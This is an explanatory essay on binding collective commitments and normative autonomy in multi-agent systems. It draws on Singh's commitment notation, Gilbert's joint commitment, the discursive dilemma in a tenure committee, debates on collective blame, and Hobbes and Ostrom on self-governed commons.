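# Binding collective commitments and normative autonomy in multi-agent systems

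## What a binding collective commitment is

A binding collective commitment is an undertaking that the members of a group make together, that no member can cancel alone, and that something holds them to. Philosophers study such commitments among people who walk, dance or make agreements together, and computer scientists study them in multi-agent systems, where several artificial agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An agent may be a trading program, a warehouse robot or a language model that can send messages and use tools. When the agents have different makers and owners, nobody can order them all to cooperate, so they need another basis for relying on one another. Norms, the standards of conduct to which a group holds its members, can provide one. Normative autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by norms, and a single agent or, more controversially, a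 group may have it.

A simulation of agents sharing a bicycle shows why agents would want to bind themselves. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations*, Scott, Mertzani and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that pedal a bicycle with many seats around a grid, looking for rewards and avoiding a threat that can end the ride. The bicycle's motion is a shared good because it carries every member, including those who don't pedal.

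Suppose there are eight riders, that pedalling uses 3 units of a rider's energy, and that each rider's pedalling brings 1 unit of benefit to all eight. A rider who pedals uses 3 and gets 1 back, so pedalling leaves it 2 worse off whatever the other seven do. Yet each rider ends up with 8 − 3 = 5 if all eight pedal, and with 0 if nobody does. This is a social dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. An agreement to pedal would solve the dilemma, provided the agreement still affects what the riders do once the pedalling starts.

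### Commitments between two agents

Collective commitments are usually built from social commitments. A social commitment is an obligation one agent owes another to bring something about if a stated condition holds. The computer scientist Munindar Singh gave the idea much of its present form. In Singh (1999), *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, a commitment links a debtor to the creditor it owes, inside a "context group" that hears disputes between them. His later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, splits what the debtor owes into a condition and a result, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

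For example, one agent might work for a parcel firm and another for a shop. The commitment C(shipper, shop, the shop has paid, the parcel has reached the customer) can go through the following events.

| Event | What it means | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes the commitment on | The shipper sends the shop an offer |
| Detach | The condition comes true | The shop pays |
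| Discharge | The result comes true | The parcel reaches the customer |
| Release | The creditor or the context group lets the debtor off | The shop no longer wants the delivery |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes the commitment, as far as the group's policy allows | The shipper withdraws |
| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | A local courier accepts the job |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The shop passes the order to a sister shop |
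| Violate | The condition holds but the result fails | The shop has paid and no parcel arrives |

The customer benefits from the delivery, but the shop is the creditor, so the shop is the one that can release the shipper. The order of events does not matter much, because a shipper that delivers before the shop pays has still discharged its commitment. A policy on cancellation could forbid the debtor from ever cancelling or let it cancel at will. Singh thinks the interesting cases lie in between, such as a rule that the shipper may withdraw only if the shop has cancelled its own promise to pay.

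None of this depends on either agent's mental state. Singh imagines that Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera merely to keep her from taking up another offer, and that Alessia sees through it. Neither believes the sale will happen, but the commitment still exists. Alessia can file a complaint, which she could not do if the commitment consisted of their shared beliefs. Defining commitments by mutual belief would also be impractical, because agents that exchange messages with unpredictable delays cannot in general reach a state in which each believes a thing, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. A record of who offered what to whom is much easier to obtain.

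Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) apply this notation to language models in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. They write a commitment as C(x, y, r, u) and give the example of a testing agent that owes a coding agent test results once the coding agent has submitted its code. A violation triggers a further commitment, such as handing the work to a human reviewer. The proposal is mostly a plan so far. They had built the core of the single agent, but experiments on teams governed by norms were still future work.

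### Commitments that a group makes together

Our eight riders could try relying on commitments between pairs. If each promises each of the others to pedal, they create 56 commitments; if each promises the group, they create eight. Singh would model a team the second way, as an agent to which the members owe commitments, because members can then join or leave one at a time without even knowing who else belongs. But commitments between pairs can also end one at a time, since whoever may cancel or release one can do so without asking the rest, and every rider who drops out makes the ride worse for those who stay. A strict policy on cancelling would help, but the riders would have to be committed to the policy, and that commitment would also need to be explained.

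A person who decides to have lunch at a certain café has committed herself, and can undo this by changing her mind. A joint commitment, as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2015) describes it in *Joint Commitment*, needs at least two people. Each must openly express readiness to enter it, and it must be common knowledge between them that both have done so. For example, one person can ask "Shall we dance?" and the other reply "Yes! Let's." The two commit each other as one body only when the second replies, and from then on neither can rescind the commitment without the other. Each is also committed to doing his or her own part, and neither can rescind that commitment alone because neither created it alone. The parties can agree beforehand to different terms, such as leaving decisions to one of them.

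The commitment gives each party standing to hold the others to it. If Anna and Marco have agreed to wait together for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna may demand that he stay and rebuke him if he goes. Gilbert argues that every agreement, whatever its content, creates a right of this kind, and that rival accounts cannot explain it. One rival account holds that Marco ought to stay because Anna has come to rely on him. Gilbert replies that reliance usually accompanies an agreement but is not part of it, so it cannot be the source of a right that belongs to the agreement itself.

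Accounts of joint commitment rely heavily on intuitions about small cases, and those intuitions conflict. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* discusses one of Gilbert's cases, in which Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill and Ned silently decides on the way to go only halfway. Gilbert holds that the shared intention survives his change of mind. It would not survive under an older definition from computer science, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's "joint persistent goal". As *Towards Flexible Teamwork* explains it, the joint goal dissolves as soon as one member privately concludes that it is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, but that member must still bring the others to the same belief. Ned would no longer be committed to reaching the top, but he would be at fault for not telling Olive. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* also defends a weaker form of commitment, arguing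 that unexpected events can dissolve it. This exception matters for a group that acts under uncertainty, because a member who wants to leave could claim that many events were unexpected.

There is a wider dispute about what collective attitudes are made of. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) contrasts Michael Bratman, who builds collective intention out of individual intentions and beliefs, with Gilbert and others who deny that anyone can. The logicians Barbara Dunin-Kęplicz and Rineke Verbrugge take the building approach. Their definition of collective commitment, in Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2004), *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, has three fixed parts. A group G is collectively committed to a goal φ by a plan P when:

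- the members mutually intend φ, so that each intends it, each intends that all intend it, and so on;
- carrying out P would in fact achieve φ;
- for every action in P, some member has a social commitment to a member of the group (usually another one) to perform it.

A fourth ingredient, awareness, is adjustable. For example, suppose a team of three wants to prove a theorem. One agent proves two lemmas, another derives the theorem from them, and a third checks all the proofs. In the "robust" version of the commitment, everyone knows who has promised what. In the "strong" version, everyone knows only that someone has promised to do each task. The "weak" version drops the shared belief that the plan will work. "Team commitment" drops the shared knowledge that every task has been promised, which leaves the members with a common goal and their own piece of work. "Distributed commitment" involves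 the least awareness and suits a spy ring in which a mastermind hands out the jobs and the spies may know neither the goal nor each other.

A designer can use this definition as a specification for software, although the logic is computationally hard and no single algorithm handles every case well. The definition also often lets a team adapt to changed circumstances by revising a few pairwise commitments, without reconsidering the whole plan.

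Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge expressly set aside obligation, which is the strongest part of Gilbert's account. They define a social commitment by the debtor's intention, the creditor's interest and their shared awareness of both. If the lemma prover loses its intention to prove the second lemma without telling the team, then by this definition its social commitment no longer exists and it has broken nothing, but by Gilbert's account it still owes the team a proof. Gilbert's account is the useful one for a group that wants to keep a shared good, and a collective commitment has to include the rule that no member can cancel it alone. The plan and the pairwise tasks then determine what each member has to do.

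### Force and standing

A commitment can be binding in two senses, and it can be binding in one without the other. It is effectively binding if a breach is impossible or would not benefit the party committing it. It is normatively binding if a breach wrongs someone, who may then complain or demand redress. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert treats the standing to demand an action, the standing to rebuke its omission and the other party's obligation to perform it as the same relation. This suggests that a practical way to test whether a commitment is normatively binding is to check whether anyone would have a right to complain about a breach.

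In an example from Singh, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, so it has a commitment to all 120 passengers. If more than 100 turn up, it compensates those it leaves behind. They have a valid complaint, but the commitment does not bind the airline effectively, because it still profits on average from overselling.

The reverse case is Gilbert's robber, who points a gun and says "Give me your money!" Refusal does not pay, and the demand has all the force it needs, yet a victim who runs away wrongs nobody. (An agreement made at gunpoint is harder. For Gilbert an agreement gives the parties standing however it came about, though a party with standing may still be unjustified in using it.)

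Designers of artificial agents can choose between two forms of effective binding, one of which makes a breach impossible. On the bike, software could draw the agreed energy from every rider's store at each turn, leaving the riders no decision to make. Singh, following Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, calls this "regimentation" and thinks it mostly misguided, because it assumes that one engineer controls all the agents, whereas commitments are most useful among agents that nobody controls as a whole. His objection is weaker where all the agents act through one platform that executes their moves. But regimentation also prevents agents from departing from a rule that has stopped making sense, for example when a rider sees danger ahead and ought to brake.

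The members can instead leave a breach possible and attach a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a norm. The rider in the earlier example saves 2 units by not pedalling. A fine of 5 units deters this if the others detect it half the time, because the expected fine is 2.5 units. If they detect it three times in ten, the expected fine is 1.5 units and the rider still gains by coasting. Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. The riders Scott and colleagues describe cannot see how hard the others are pedalling. They have to choose between an audit that uses few resources but will probably miss a shirker and one that uses many but will probably find it, and whoever carries out the audit may also shirk.

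### Accepting norms and making them

Sanctions presuppose agents that can weigh a norm and act against it. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them. It treats norms as soft constraints, which an agent can break but may be sanctioned for breaking.

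In the late 1990s, Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum studied how an agent comes to accept a norm. In their analysis, an agent that meets a command or a common practice first forms a belief about whether it is a norm. If the agent believes it is, it then decides whether to make compliance one of its goals, and does so only if compliance serves a goal it already has. Even then, it may act on a competing goal instead. A newcomer to the bike might recognise that pedalling is the rule there, adopt the rule because it wants to keep its seat, and still coast when its energy runs low. On this account, individual normative autonomy is one agent's capacity to accept, reject or revise norms for reasons of its own. Fear of a fine counts as such a reason, so the standard is easy to meet.

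Collective normative autonomy is a collective's capacity to set its own norms and to bear obligations that are not reducible to those of its members. A collective can lack this capacity even when its members are autonomous. For example, each member might be free to refuse a norm, but the members might have no way to change it together.

The riders in the simulation have at least part of this capacity, because they negotiate their own rules before setting off, including rules about which rules they may later change. Whether such a group can owe anything in its own right is disputed. The same four questions apply to the bike and to every other group that tries to bind itself:

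1. Whom does the commitment bind? It may be each member separately, the members together or the group as a body, and a newcomer who never agreed to anything may or may not be among them.
2. What holds them to it? The answer may be a mechanism that rules out breach, a sanction, the standing of others to complain, or only the members' present intentions.
3. Does the shared good survive uncertainty and defection? Riders who all pedal when the threat is certain may stop when it is merely likely, or when one of them is seen to coast.
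4. Who may revise the commitment, and who answers for it? The power to change a rule and the duty to make good the harm it does can lie with different parties, and an outsider whom the bike runs over will want to know which of them to approach.

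## A committee that decides what no member believes

Whether a group can owe anything in its own right depends partly on whether it can hold a view of its own. A group agent is a group organised to form and act on its own judgments and goals. Philosophers who believe in group agents often use small voting committees as examples, where an observer can compare each member's opinion with the result. Such a committee can reach a decision that every member thinks is wrong.

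### Three members and one candidate

A university asks a committee of three whether a lecturer should get tenure, a permanent post. Under the rules, he gets it if and only if he excels in teaching, research and service. The example comes from the philosopher David Copp, and *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (Botting, 2011) spells out what each member believes.

| | Excels in teaching? | Excels in research? | Excels in service? | Grant tenure? |
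|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

Every member applies the rule correctly. Each thinks the candidate fails one criterion, so each votes against tenure. But the four majority answers cannot all be right, and a committee that reports them all tells the candidate that he meets every requirement but is denied tenure. This happens because a different pair of members forms the majority on each criterion, and no member belongs to all three pairs.

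The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986 in courts where several judges decide a case, but it does not depend on legal doctrine. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe workers who vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss is bearable, yet every worker opposes the sacrifice. Philip Pettit named the general problem the "discursive dilemma". List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority voting can produce it whenever the questions include three or more claims that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. An example is the set of claims that the candidate excels in teaching, that she excels in research, that she excels in service, and that she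 should not get tenure.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

The committee might look for a rule other than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that every rule fails at least one of the following conditions, provided that two or more people are judging two independent claims and the further claim that both are true:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
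- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members swap opinions with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's answers are also complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.

Majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. For a committee of three, a short argument shows why no other rule meets all the conditions either. Suppose the criteria are only teaching and research, without service. Member 1 thinks the candidate excels in teaching and research, Member 2 only in research, and Member 3 only in teaching. Three claims have exactly two supporters each: that he excels in research (Members 1 and 2), that he excels in teaching (Members 1 and 3), and that he does not excel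 in both (Members 2 and 3).

Anonymity means the rule cannot depend on which two people support a claim, and systematicity means it cannot depend on what the claim is about. So the rule must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the committee contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the committee to accept their opposites. It would then hold that he does not excel in research, does not excel in teaching, and excels in both, which is also a contradiction. The argument does not rely on majority voting, so raising or lowering the number of votes needed would not help.

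Later theorems ruled out some of the easier solutions. According to List's review, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed that a group that gives up anonymity but keeps the other conditions is left only with dictatorships, in which one fixed person's opinions always become the group's. Systematicity can also be relaxed so that the group's answer to each question still depends only on the members' answers to that question, but may depend on them differently from one question to the next. Dictatorship is again the only option if the questions are closely enough connected and the group must adopt any set of opinions that all its members share.

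### What the committee has to give up

Committees mostly choose between two procedures. In a premise-based procedure, the members vote on each criterion and deduce the verdict from the results. The candidate has a majority for teaching, for research and for service, so he gets tenure. The committee can give consistent reasons for its decision, but it has overruled its members' unanimous view that he should not get tenure.

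In a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on tenure, and the candidate is turned down. This respects their verdicts, but the committee can tell him only that he fails at least one criterion. It cannot tell him which, because a majority finds in his favour on each. If he wanted to appeal, he would have no particular finding to contest.

Both procedures violate systematicity because they count votes on some questions and not on others. Choosing between them is itself a judgment. As List and Pettit point out, only the group's own agreement determines which claims to settle first.

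The tenure committee would gain little from other solutions. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, describes a supermajority rule that keeps a group's judgments on k claims consistent by accepting a claim only with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With four claims, the threshold is above three quarters, so a committee of three must be unanimous. The committee would then deny tenure and hold no opinion about teaching, research or service. Alternatively, the university could let a chair decide whenever the votes conflict, but this would give one member more weight than the others.

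Discussion might also bring the members closer together. Majority voting avoids the dilemma if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group's opinions are then those of the person in the middle. Our three members cannot form such a line, because each is the lone dissenter on one criterion and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If discussion changed their views enough for them to form one, the dilemma would disappear, but every view the committee held would also be held by at least one member.

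A committee that wants to treat its members equally and give reasons for what it does therefore has some motive to adopt the premise-based procedure. If it does, it will sometimes hold a view that no member holds. A further question is whether the committee can be at fault when no member is.

### Blame without a blameworthy member

Copp argued in 2007 that it can, and replied to his critics in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). He distinguishes two strengths of obligation. An agent has a pro tanto obligation when it has a moral reason to act that other considerations may defeat, and an obligation all things considered when nothing defeats that reason. He divides responsibility in the same way, so an agent with a good excuse may be responsible pro tanto but not all things considered.

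This gives Copp's thesis a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a collective can be responsible all things considered when its members are responsible only pro tanto. In the strong version, a collective can be responsible when no member is responsible even pro tanto. In *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents*, Ludwig (2007) explains that this is meant to show that if we correctly blame a collective when it would be a mistake to assign any related blame to its members, the collective must be an agent over and above them. Ludwig rejects the argument by re-examining the cases.

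One of these concerns a prison board whose members, Bob, Carol, Ted and Alice, vote on a resolution to improve security. Only Carol supports it, so it fails. Soon afterwards, poor security leads to a riot in which people are hurt. Copp supposes that Bob, Ted and Alice each had a good private reason for their vote. In his view, these reasons excuse the three members but not the board, which had a duty to keep the prison safe.

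Ludwig imagines that Ted is the only member of the board and has the same excuse. He argues that if the board is to blame, Ted must be too, because there is nobody else, and that if the excuse fails when Ted is the only member, it also fails when he has colleagues. Botting answers that Ted's reasons need not transfer to the board, even if he is its only member. A threat to Ted's family, for example, might excuse Ted, but it would not give a prison board a reason to leave the prison insecure.

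Botting relies here on another of Copp's cases, in which a kidnapper tells a prime minister at gunpoint to release a prisoner or die. Only she has the authority to release him, and she does. Copp excuses her and blames the government. Ludwig considers her blameworthy, because someone who freely takes that office accepts that its duties come before her own life, though punishing her might be pointless. Botting replies that how much an office demands depends on each group's rules, and he concludes that the weak thesis survives.

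The prime minister's case seems less secure than Botting allows. The government could have refused only through her, so it is unclear what the government should have done that she is excused for not doing. In the prison case, the members may also be individually at fault. If three people had private reasons to vote against the prison's interest, they could perhaps have stepped aside, and each could answer for failing to do so. Copp's case would have to rule this out as well.

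The tenure committee example is meant to establish the strong thesis. Copp considers the rejection unfair because the committee told the candidate that he excels in every area and then refused him tenure. Copp blames the university. The members voted honestly and followed the procedure, and he stipulates that its designers could not reasonably have expected the problem.

Ludwig blames those designers, because failing to anticipate a problem does not generally excuse people from responsibility. He allows that some consequences are too hard to foresee for anyone to be blamed, but in that case the university should be excused too, since a group cannot foresee what none of its members could. Botting objects that the designers cannot be at fault, because Copp has expressly ruled out culpable ignorance. Botting still does not think the case works, because everyone in it acts on the university's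 own rules and purposes, without the kind of private reasons that separated Ted from his board. An excuse that covers the committee is therefore likely to cover the university too.

Ludwig's argument is stronger here than in the prison case, because it is hard to see what the university did wrong if everybody in it acted reasonably on what anyone could have known. He also concedes that the university may owe the candidate redress even if it is not to blame, and this matters more for binding commitments than the dispute about blame. Owing redress would be enough to bind the university normatively, because the candidate could demand it from the university without first showing that a professor was at fault. Particular people would still have to carry out the duty by reopening the file or signing the letter, but the obligation is the university's own in the sense that no individual owes the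 candidate a post.

### Do groups have minds of their own?

Christian List and Philip Pettit draw a stronger conclusion from the voting results, which is that some groups literally are agents. This position, called group-agent realism, does not suppose that a group contains anything besides organised people. On their account, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, explains that the same individual opinions can lead to conflicting group opinions under premise-based and conclusion-based voting procedures. Realists infer that we cannot explain what the group does from its members' opinions alone, and that we need to credit it with opinions of its own.

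Botting argues in reply that when a committee grants tenure, its belief is nothing over and above its members' beliefs about the criteria and their acceptance of a rule for combining those beliefs. He grants the committee a weak autonomy because it can hold a view that no member holds, but this does not put it on a par with a person.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, uses the dilemma to argue against realism about group agency. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing what went on in her brain. A group cannot tell us its intention this way, so we can identify it only by applying some rule, such as majority voting, to what the members think. When the rule gives contradictory answers, Flanagan concludes that the group is to that extent not rational, and he sees no reason to posit a rational mind behind the votes.

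The US Supreme Court is a useful test of this because its justices publish their reasons. Scholars have found scores of cases in which a majority agreed on the outcome but no majority supported the reasons behind it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines how later courts treat such decisions. Sometimes a majority of the justices share a general rationale, but only a minority supports each premise for it. Later courts should give those premises as much force as the rationale if the Court has a coherent mind of its own, but less if the Court's view is only what most justices think. The paper concludes that the dilemma reveals no gap between the Court's attitudes and those of its members. However, this evidence concerns how lawyers treat one court, which decides cases by counting votes on the outcome, so it has less bearing on a group that has adopted a premise-based procedure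 and keeps to it.

Moen's objection does apply to such a group. The realist argument depends on members reporting their opinions honestly, and they may have good reason not to. Suppose our committee uses the premise-based procedure and Member 1 expects it to grant tenure, which she opposes. She believes that the candidate excels in teaching. If she dishonestly votes no on teaching, only Member 3 votes yes, so the criterion fails and the committee denies tenure. The committee also records a finding that the candidate does not excel in teaching, although two of its three members believe that he does.

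Moen concludes from this that the members' preferences control the outcome, and that the procedure from which the group's mind was supposed to emerge has no independent effect. Members who set the agenda can also control the outcome through their choice of questions. He still accepts that group agents can be a useful fiction, as when scholars of international relations model a country as if it had beliefs about its neighbour's army.

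Realists can reply that a member who cares more about getting each criterion right than about the verdict has no motive to lie, and that a group might recruit or encourage such members. List and Pettit suggest two ways of making members prefer sincerity, but Moen doubts that either would work and argues that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity. A realist could also point out that people remain agents even though they can be manipulated, for example by a dishonest adviser who feeds them false evidence. The comparison is imperfect, because the committee is manipulated by its own members, who have their own aims.

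Realism about group agency can still hold for groups whose members vote honestly, but strategic voting makes that agency depend on how the members behave. A group does not need a mind to be held to a commitment. As with Singh's commitments between two agents, a record of who has undertaken what is enough, and a procedure that everyone recognises can supply that record for a group. Realism would add a reason to treat the group itself as having made its commitments.

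### When the members are artificial

The theorem applies to any judges whose opinions are complete and consistent, so a panel of three programs can face the same dilemma as three professors. Three copies of one program that read the same file might avoid the dilemma by agreeing on everything, but their collective view would then be the same as each copy's own view.

Software can also carry out the procedure. Human members who saw that they were about to grant tenure to someone they all considered unqualified could stop and argue. If a program counts the votes on the criteria and sends the letter, the members can't intervene unless its designer gave them a way to do so. The result binds them in practice, whether or not they still have reason to stand by it.

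The case for the weak thesis is harder to make for a program built only to sit on a committee. Ted's excuse rested on his private life apart from the board. The program has no comparable reasons, so nothing would excuse it without also excusing the committee. If an agent represents an outside owner, however, the owner's interests could pull it away from the committee's task, much as Ted's private reasons did. They could also give it a motive to vote strategically. A single designer who controlled all the members could try to make them sincere, but owners with competing interests would each have to trust the others to make their agents sincere.

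Ludwig's reply has a different result when the committee is made up of programs. The person who wrote the tenure procedure belonged to the university, so blame that passed from the committee to the designer stayed inside the larger collective. The designer of a committee of programs is usually not a member, so if the programs cannot bear blame, the responsibility passes to someone outside the collective.

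The committee's failure no longer reduces to failures by its members, but it still reduces to failures by individual people, which is all Ludwig needs to resist the case for collective autonomy. The members' blamelessness doesn't strengthen that case either. If programs can never be blameworthy, the members of any group of programs are blameless, whatever the group is like. Botting would go further, since on his view a collective's moral properties derive from those of its members, so a collective whose members had none would have none itself.

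Outside designers weaken the case in another way. If the designer wrote the procedure and answers for the results, the committee neither sets its own norms nor bears its own obligations. We could count the company that built the programs as part of the collective. Ludwig's reply would then work as it did for the university, but any autonomy would belong to the company.

The case is stronger when the agents write or amend the procedure themselves, as language models do in some experiments. The designer did not choose the harmful rule then, and might not have been able to foresee it. Ludwig could still ask whether it was reasonable to release agents with that power. If it was, there may be nobody to blame, but anyone harmed by the decision would still need redress. The agents could provide it only if they held funds in common and had someone to answer for them, which is one reason to ask whether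 such groups should have legal standing.

### One agent's autonomy and a group's

An individual agent and a collective can both govern themselves by norms, but they do so by different means.

| | Individual normative autonomy | Collective normative autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of judgment | The agent's own reasons, which may include private ones | The members' judgments together with a procedure for combining them |
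| Consistency over time | The agent can compare a new judgment with its earlier ones | The group needs a record of past decisions and a rule for how far they constrain new votes |
| Capacity to revise | The agent can change its mind alone | The members need a shared procedure for changing a judgment or a rule |
| Who is answerable | The agent, or its maker or owner if it cannot bear responsibility | In dispute between the collective, its members and those who designed its procedure |

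A group can contradict itself even when it votes on only one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier promises are a reason to make the cuts, but a majority may oppose them. The party can then either overrule that majority or break a promise. Individuals also come to regret their plans, but in a party some members may want to keep the promise while others want to break it.

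Revising a judgment is also harder for a group. List and Pettit suggest that a group whose votes conflict could then vote on which judgment to change. On the tenure committee this would produce a tie, because Member 1 thinks the mistake is about service, Member 2 teaching, and Member 3 research. If they rank the alternatives, their rankings may form a cycle, with a majority preferring to revise the finding on service rather than teaching, teaching rather than research, and research rather than service. The committee would need to have agreed beforehand on who would break the tie.

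Members may also have to answer for judgments they opposed. Carol voted to make the prison safer, but the philosopher Seumas Miller, another of Copp's critics, holds that she is responsible for the board's decision, along with everyone else who took part, unless perhaps she disputed it afterwards or withdrew. On this view she keeps some autonomy within the board because she can object or resign. An artificial member would have the same protection only if its designer had left it able to do either.

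## People who share a resource and enforce their own rules

Members who are free to object or resign can also break their word, so a group needs some reason to expect them to keep it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that only force can provide that reason, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He used "covenant" to mean an agreement that at least one side has to carry out later, and "the sword" to mean a power strong enough to frighten people into carrying it out.

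The argument holds even for well-meaning people. Suppose two farmers agree to harvest one field together this week and the other next week. The farmer who helps first has no assurance that the other will return the favour, so neither can safely go first, even if both would like to cooperate. Hobbes thought that people act fairly when it is safe to, and that without a common power it rarely is. He also held that reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void, so that a covenant that is not effectively binding soon stops being normatively binding too.

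In his solution, everyone covenants with everyone else to obey one person or assembly, which then punishes those who break their agreements. This sovereign promises its subjects nothing, so it cannot wrong them by breaking a promise, and they may not replace it without its permission. It can revise any rule and is not bound by any of them.

One difficulty is that the covenant that sets up the sovereign has to hold before anyone can enforce it. Unless people can keep that covenant, they will never have a sovereign, and if they can, they may be able to keep others without one. Hobbes could reply that a conqueror can become sovereign instead, since he thought people who submit to save their lives owe the same obedience. But that reply does not help a group of equals that wants to bind itself.

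### Testing the claim in a laboratory

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied whether people need a sovereign to share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a forest, where it is hard to exclude anyone and whatever one person takes is lost to the others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested in a laboratory whether people could keep agreements about such a resource without an outside authority.

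Eight participants each received the same number of tokens every round, 10 in some experiments and 25 in others. A token earned 5 cents in a safe market. It could earn more in a second market, the common pool, but the return there fell as the group invested more. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. If each participant maximized their own earnings given what the others invested, each would invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64.

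To illustrate why, suppose each token in the pool returns 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group has put in, a formula that reproduces both of these totals. With 36 tokens in the pool, each returns 14 cents, so the group earns 36 × 9 = 324 cents more than in the safe market. If a participant with an average share then adds one more token, that participant gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lose about 7.9 cents. With 64 tokens in the pool, each returns 7 cents and the group's gain over the safe market is only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum, and with 72 tokens the gain is zero.

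*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results from the series of experiments that grew out of this design. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), adds the return, net of fines, for groups that chose their own fines.

| Condition | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
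| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Imposed system of fines, no talk | 25 | 39% before the costs of fining | – |
| One discussion, then the imposed system | 25 | 85%, or 69% after costs | – |
| Fines the group chose | 25 | 93%, or 90% after fines | 4% |
| Group declined to adopt its own agreement | 25 | 56% | 42% |

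The negative figure means that the participants would have earned slightly more by leaving the pool alone.

Talking helped a great deal, although game theorists would expect it to change nothing because nobody enforces what the participants say. The participants worked out the best total investment, promised to keep to it and returned to their terminals to choose in private. Afterwards they saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They complained anyway, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the culprit to comply again. This is close to Gilbert's account of joint commitment, because the participants acted as though they had standing to rebuke anyone who broke the promise.

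Fines alone worked much less well. A participant could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. Participants did this often, though a purely selfish player never would, since the punisher pays while everyone benefits. They mostly fined heavy investors. A few who had been fined retaliated against light investors, whom they suspected of having fined them. The costs of punishment wiped out the group's gains.

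Four of the six groups agreed on a plan and set their own fines, and these groups did best. However, the participants had played earlier versions of the game, and the groups that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. The results show that people can set up an effective system of penalties for themselves, but not how much more effective it is because they chose it.

Later experiments also favour agreement over punishment. In the experiment described in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, punishment by other participants raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not participants could make agreements. Non-binding agreements were significantly more effective. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on research in which participants moved figures around a computer screen to collect tokens.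 Mestelman et al. (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, suggest that communication may be enough for people to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator.

A defender of Hobbes could point out that the laboratory already had a sovereign, since the experimenters paid out the earnings, collected the fines and stopped anyone from stealing tokens. Hobbes was worried about people who might kill one another. The experiments therefore count against the claim that every agreement needs a sword behind it, but not against the claim that agreements need background security.

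### Commons that people have kept going

Ostrom and her colleagues also screened more than 500 case studies of real resources. Among the cases detailed enough to compare, 33 of 44 groups of fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take, and 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. The researchers eventually compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers generally grew more rice and distributed water more evenly than those run by the government.

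Part of the explanation is that a distant sovereign can't see much of what people take. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal standing, but governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. A field experiment in Colombia had a similar result. People in five villages played a forest game under an imposed limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They took more than villagers elsewhere who had no imposed limit but could talk to each other. At those odds, a fine deters cheating only if it is more than sixteen times what the cheat gains.

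Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that made a commons last, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She and her colleagues counted 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do. She instead identified eight broader "design principles". A lasting commons tends to have clear boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, user participation in changing the rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, a government that recognises the users' right to organise, and, for large resources, several layers of governance.

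Three of these principles bear most directly on binding:

- **Monitoring.** Those who check on the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them. In an irrigation system where farmers take turns, for example, the farmer who is next in line has a good reason to notice if the previous one runs over time.
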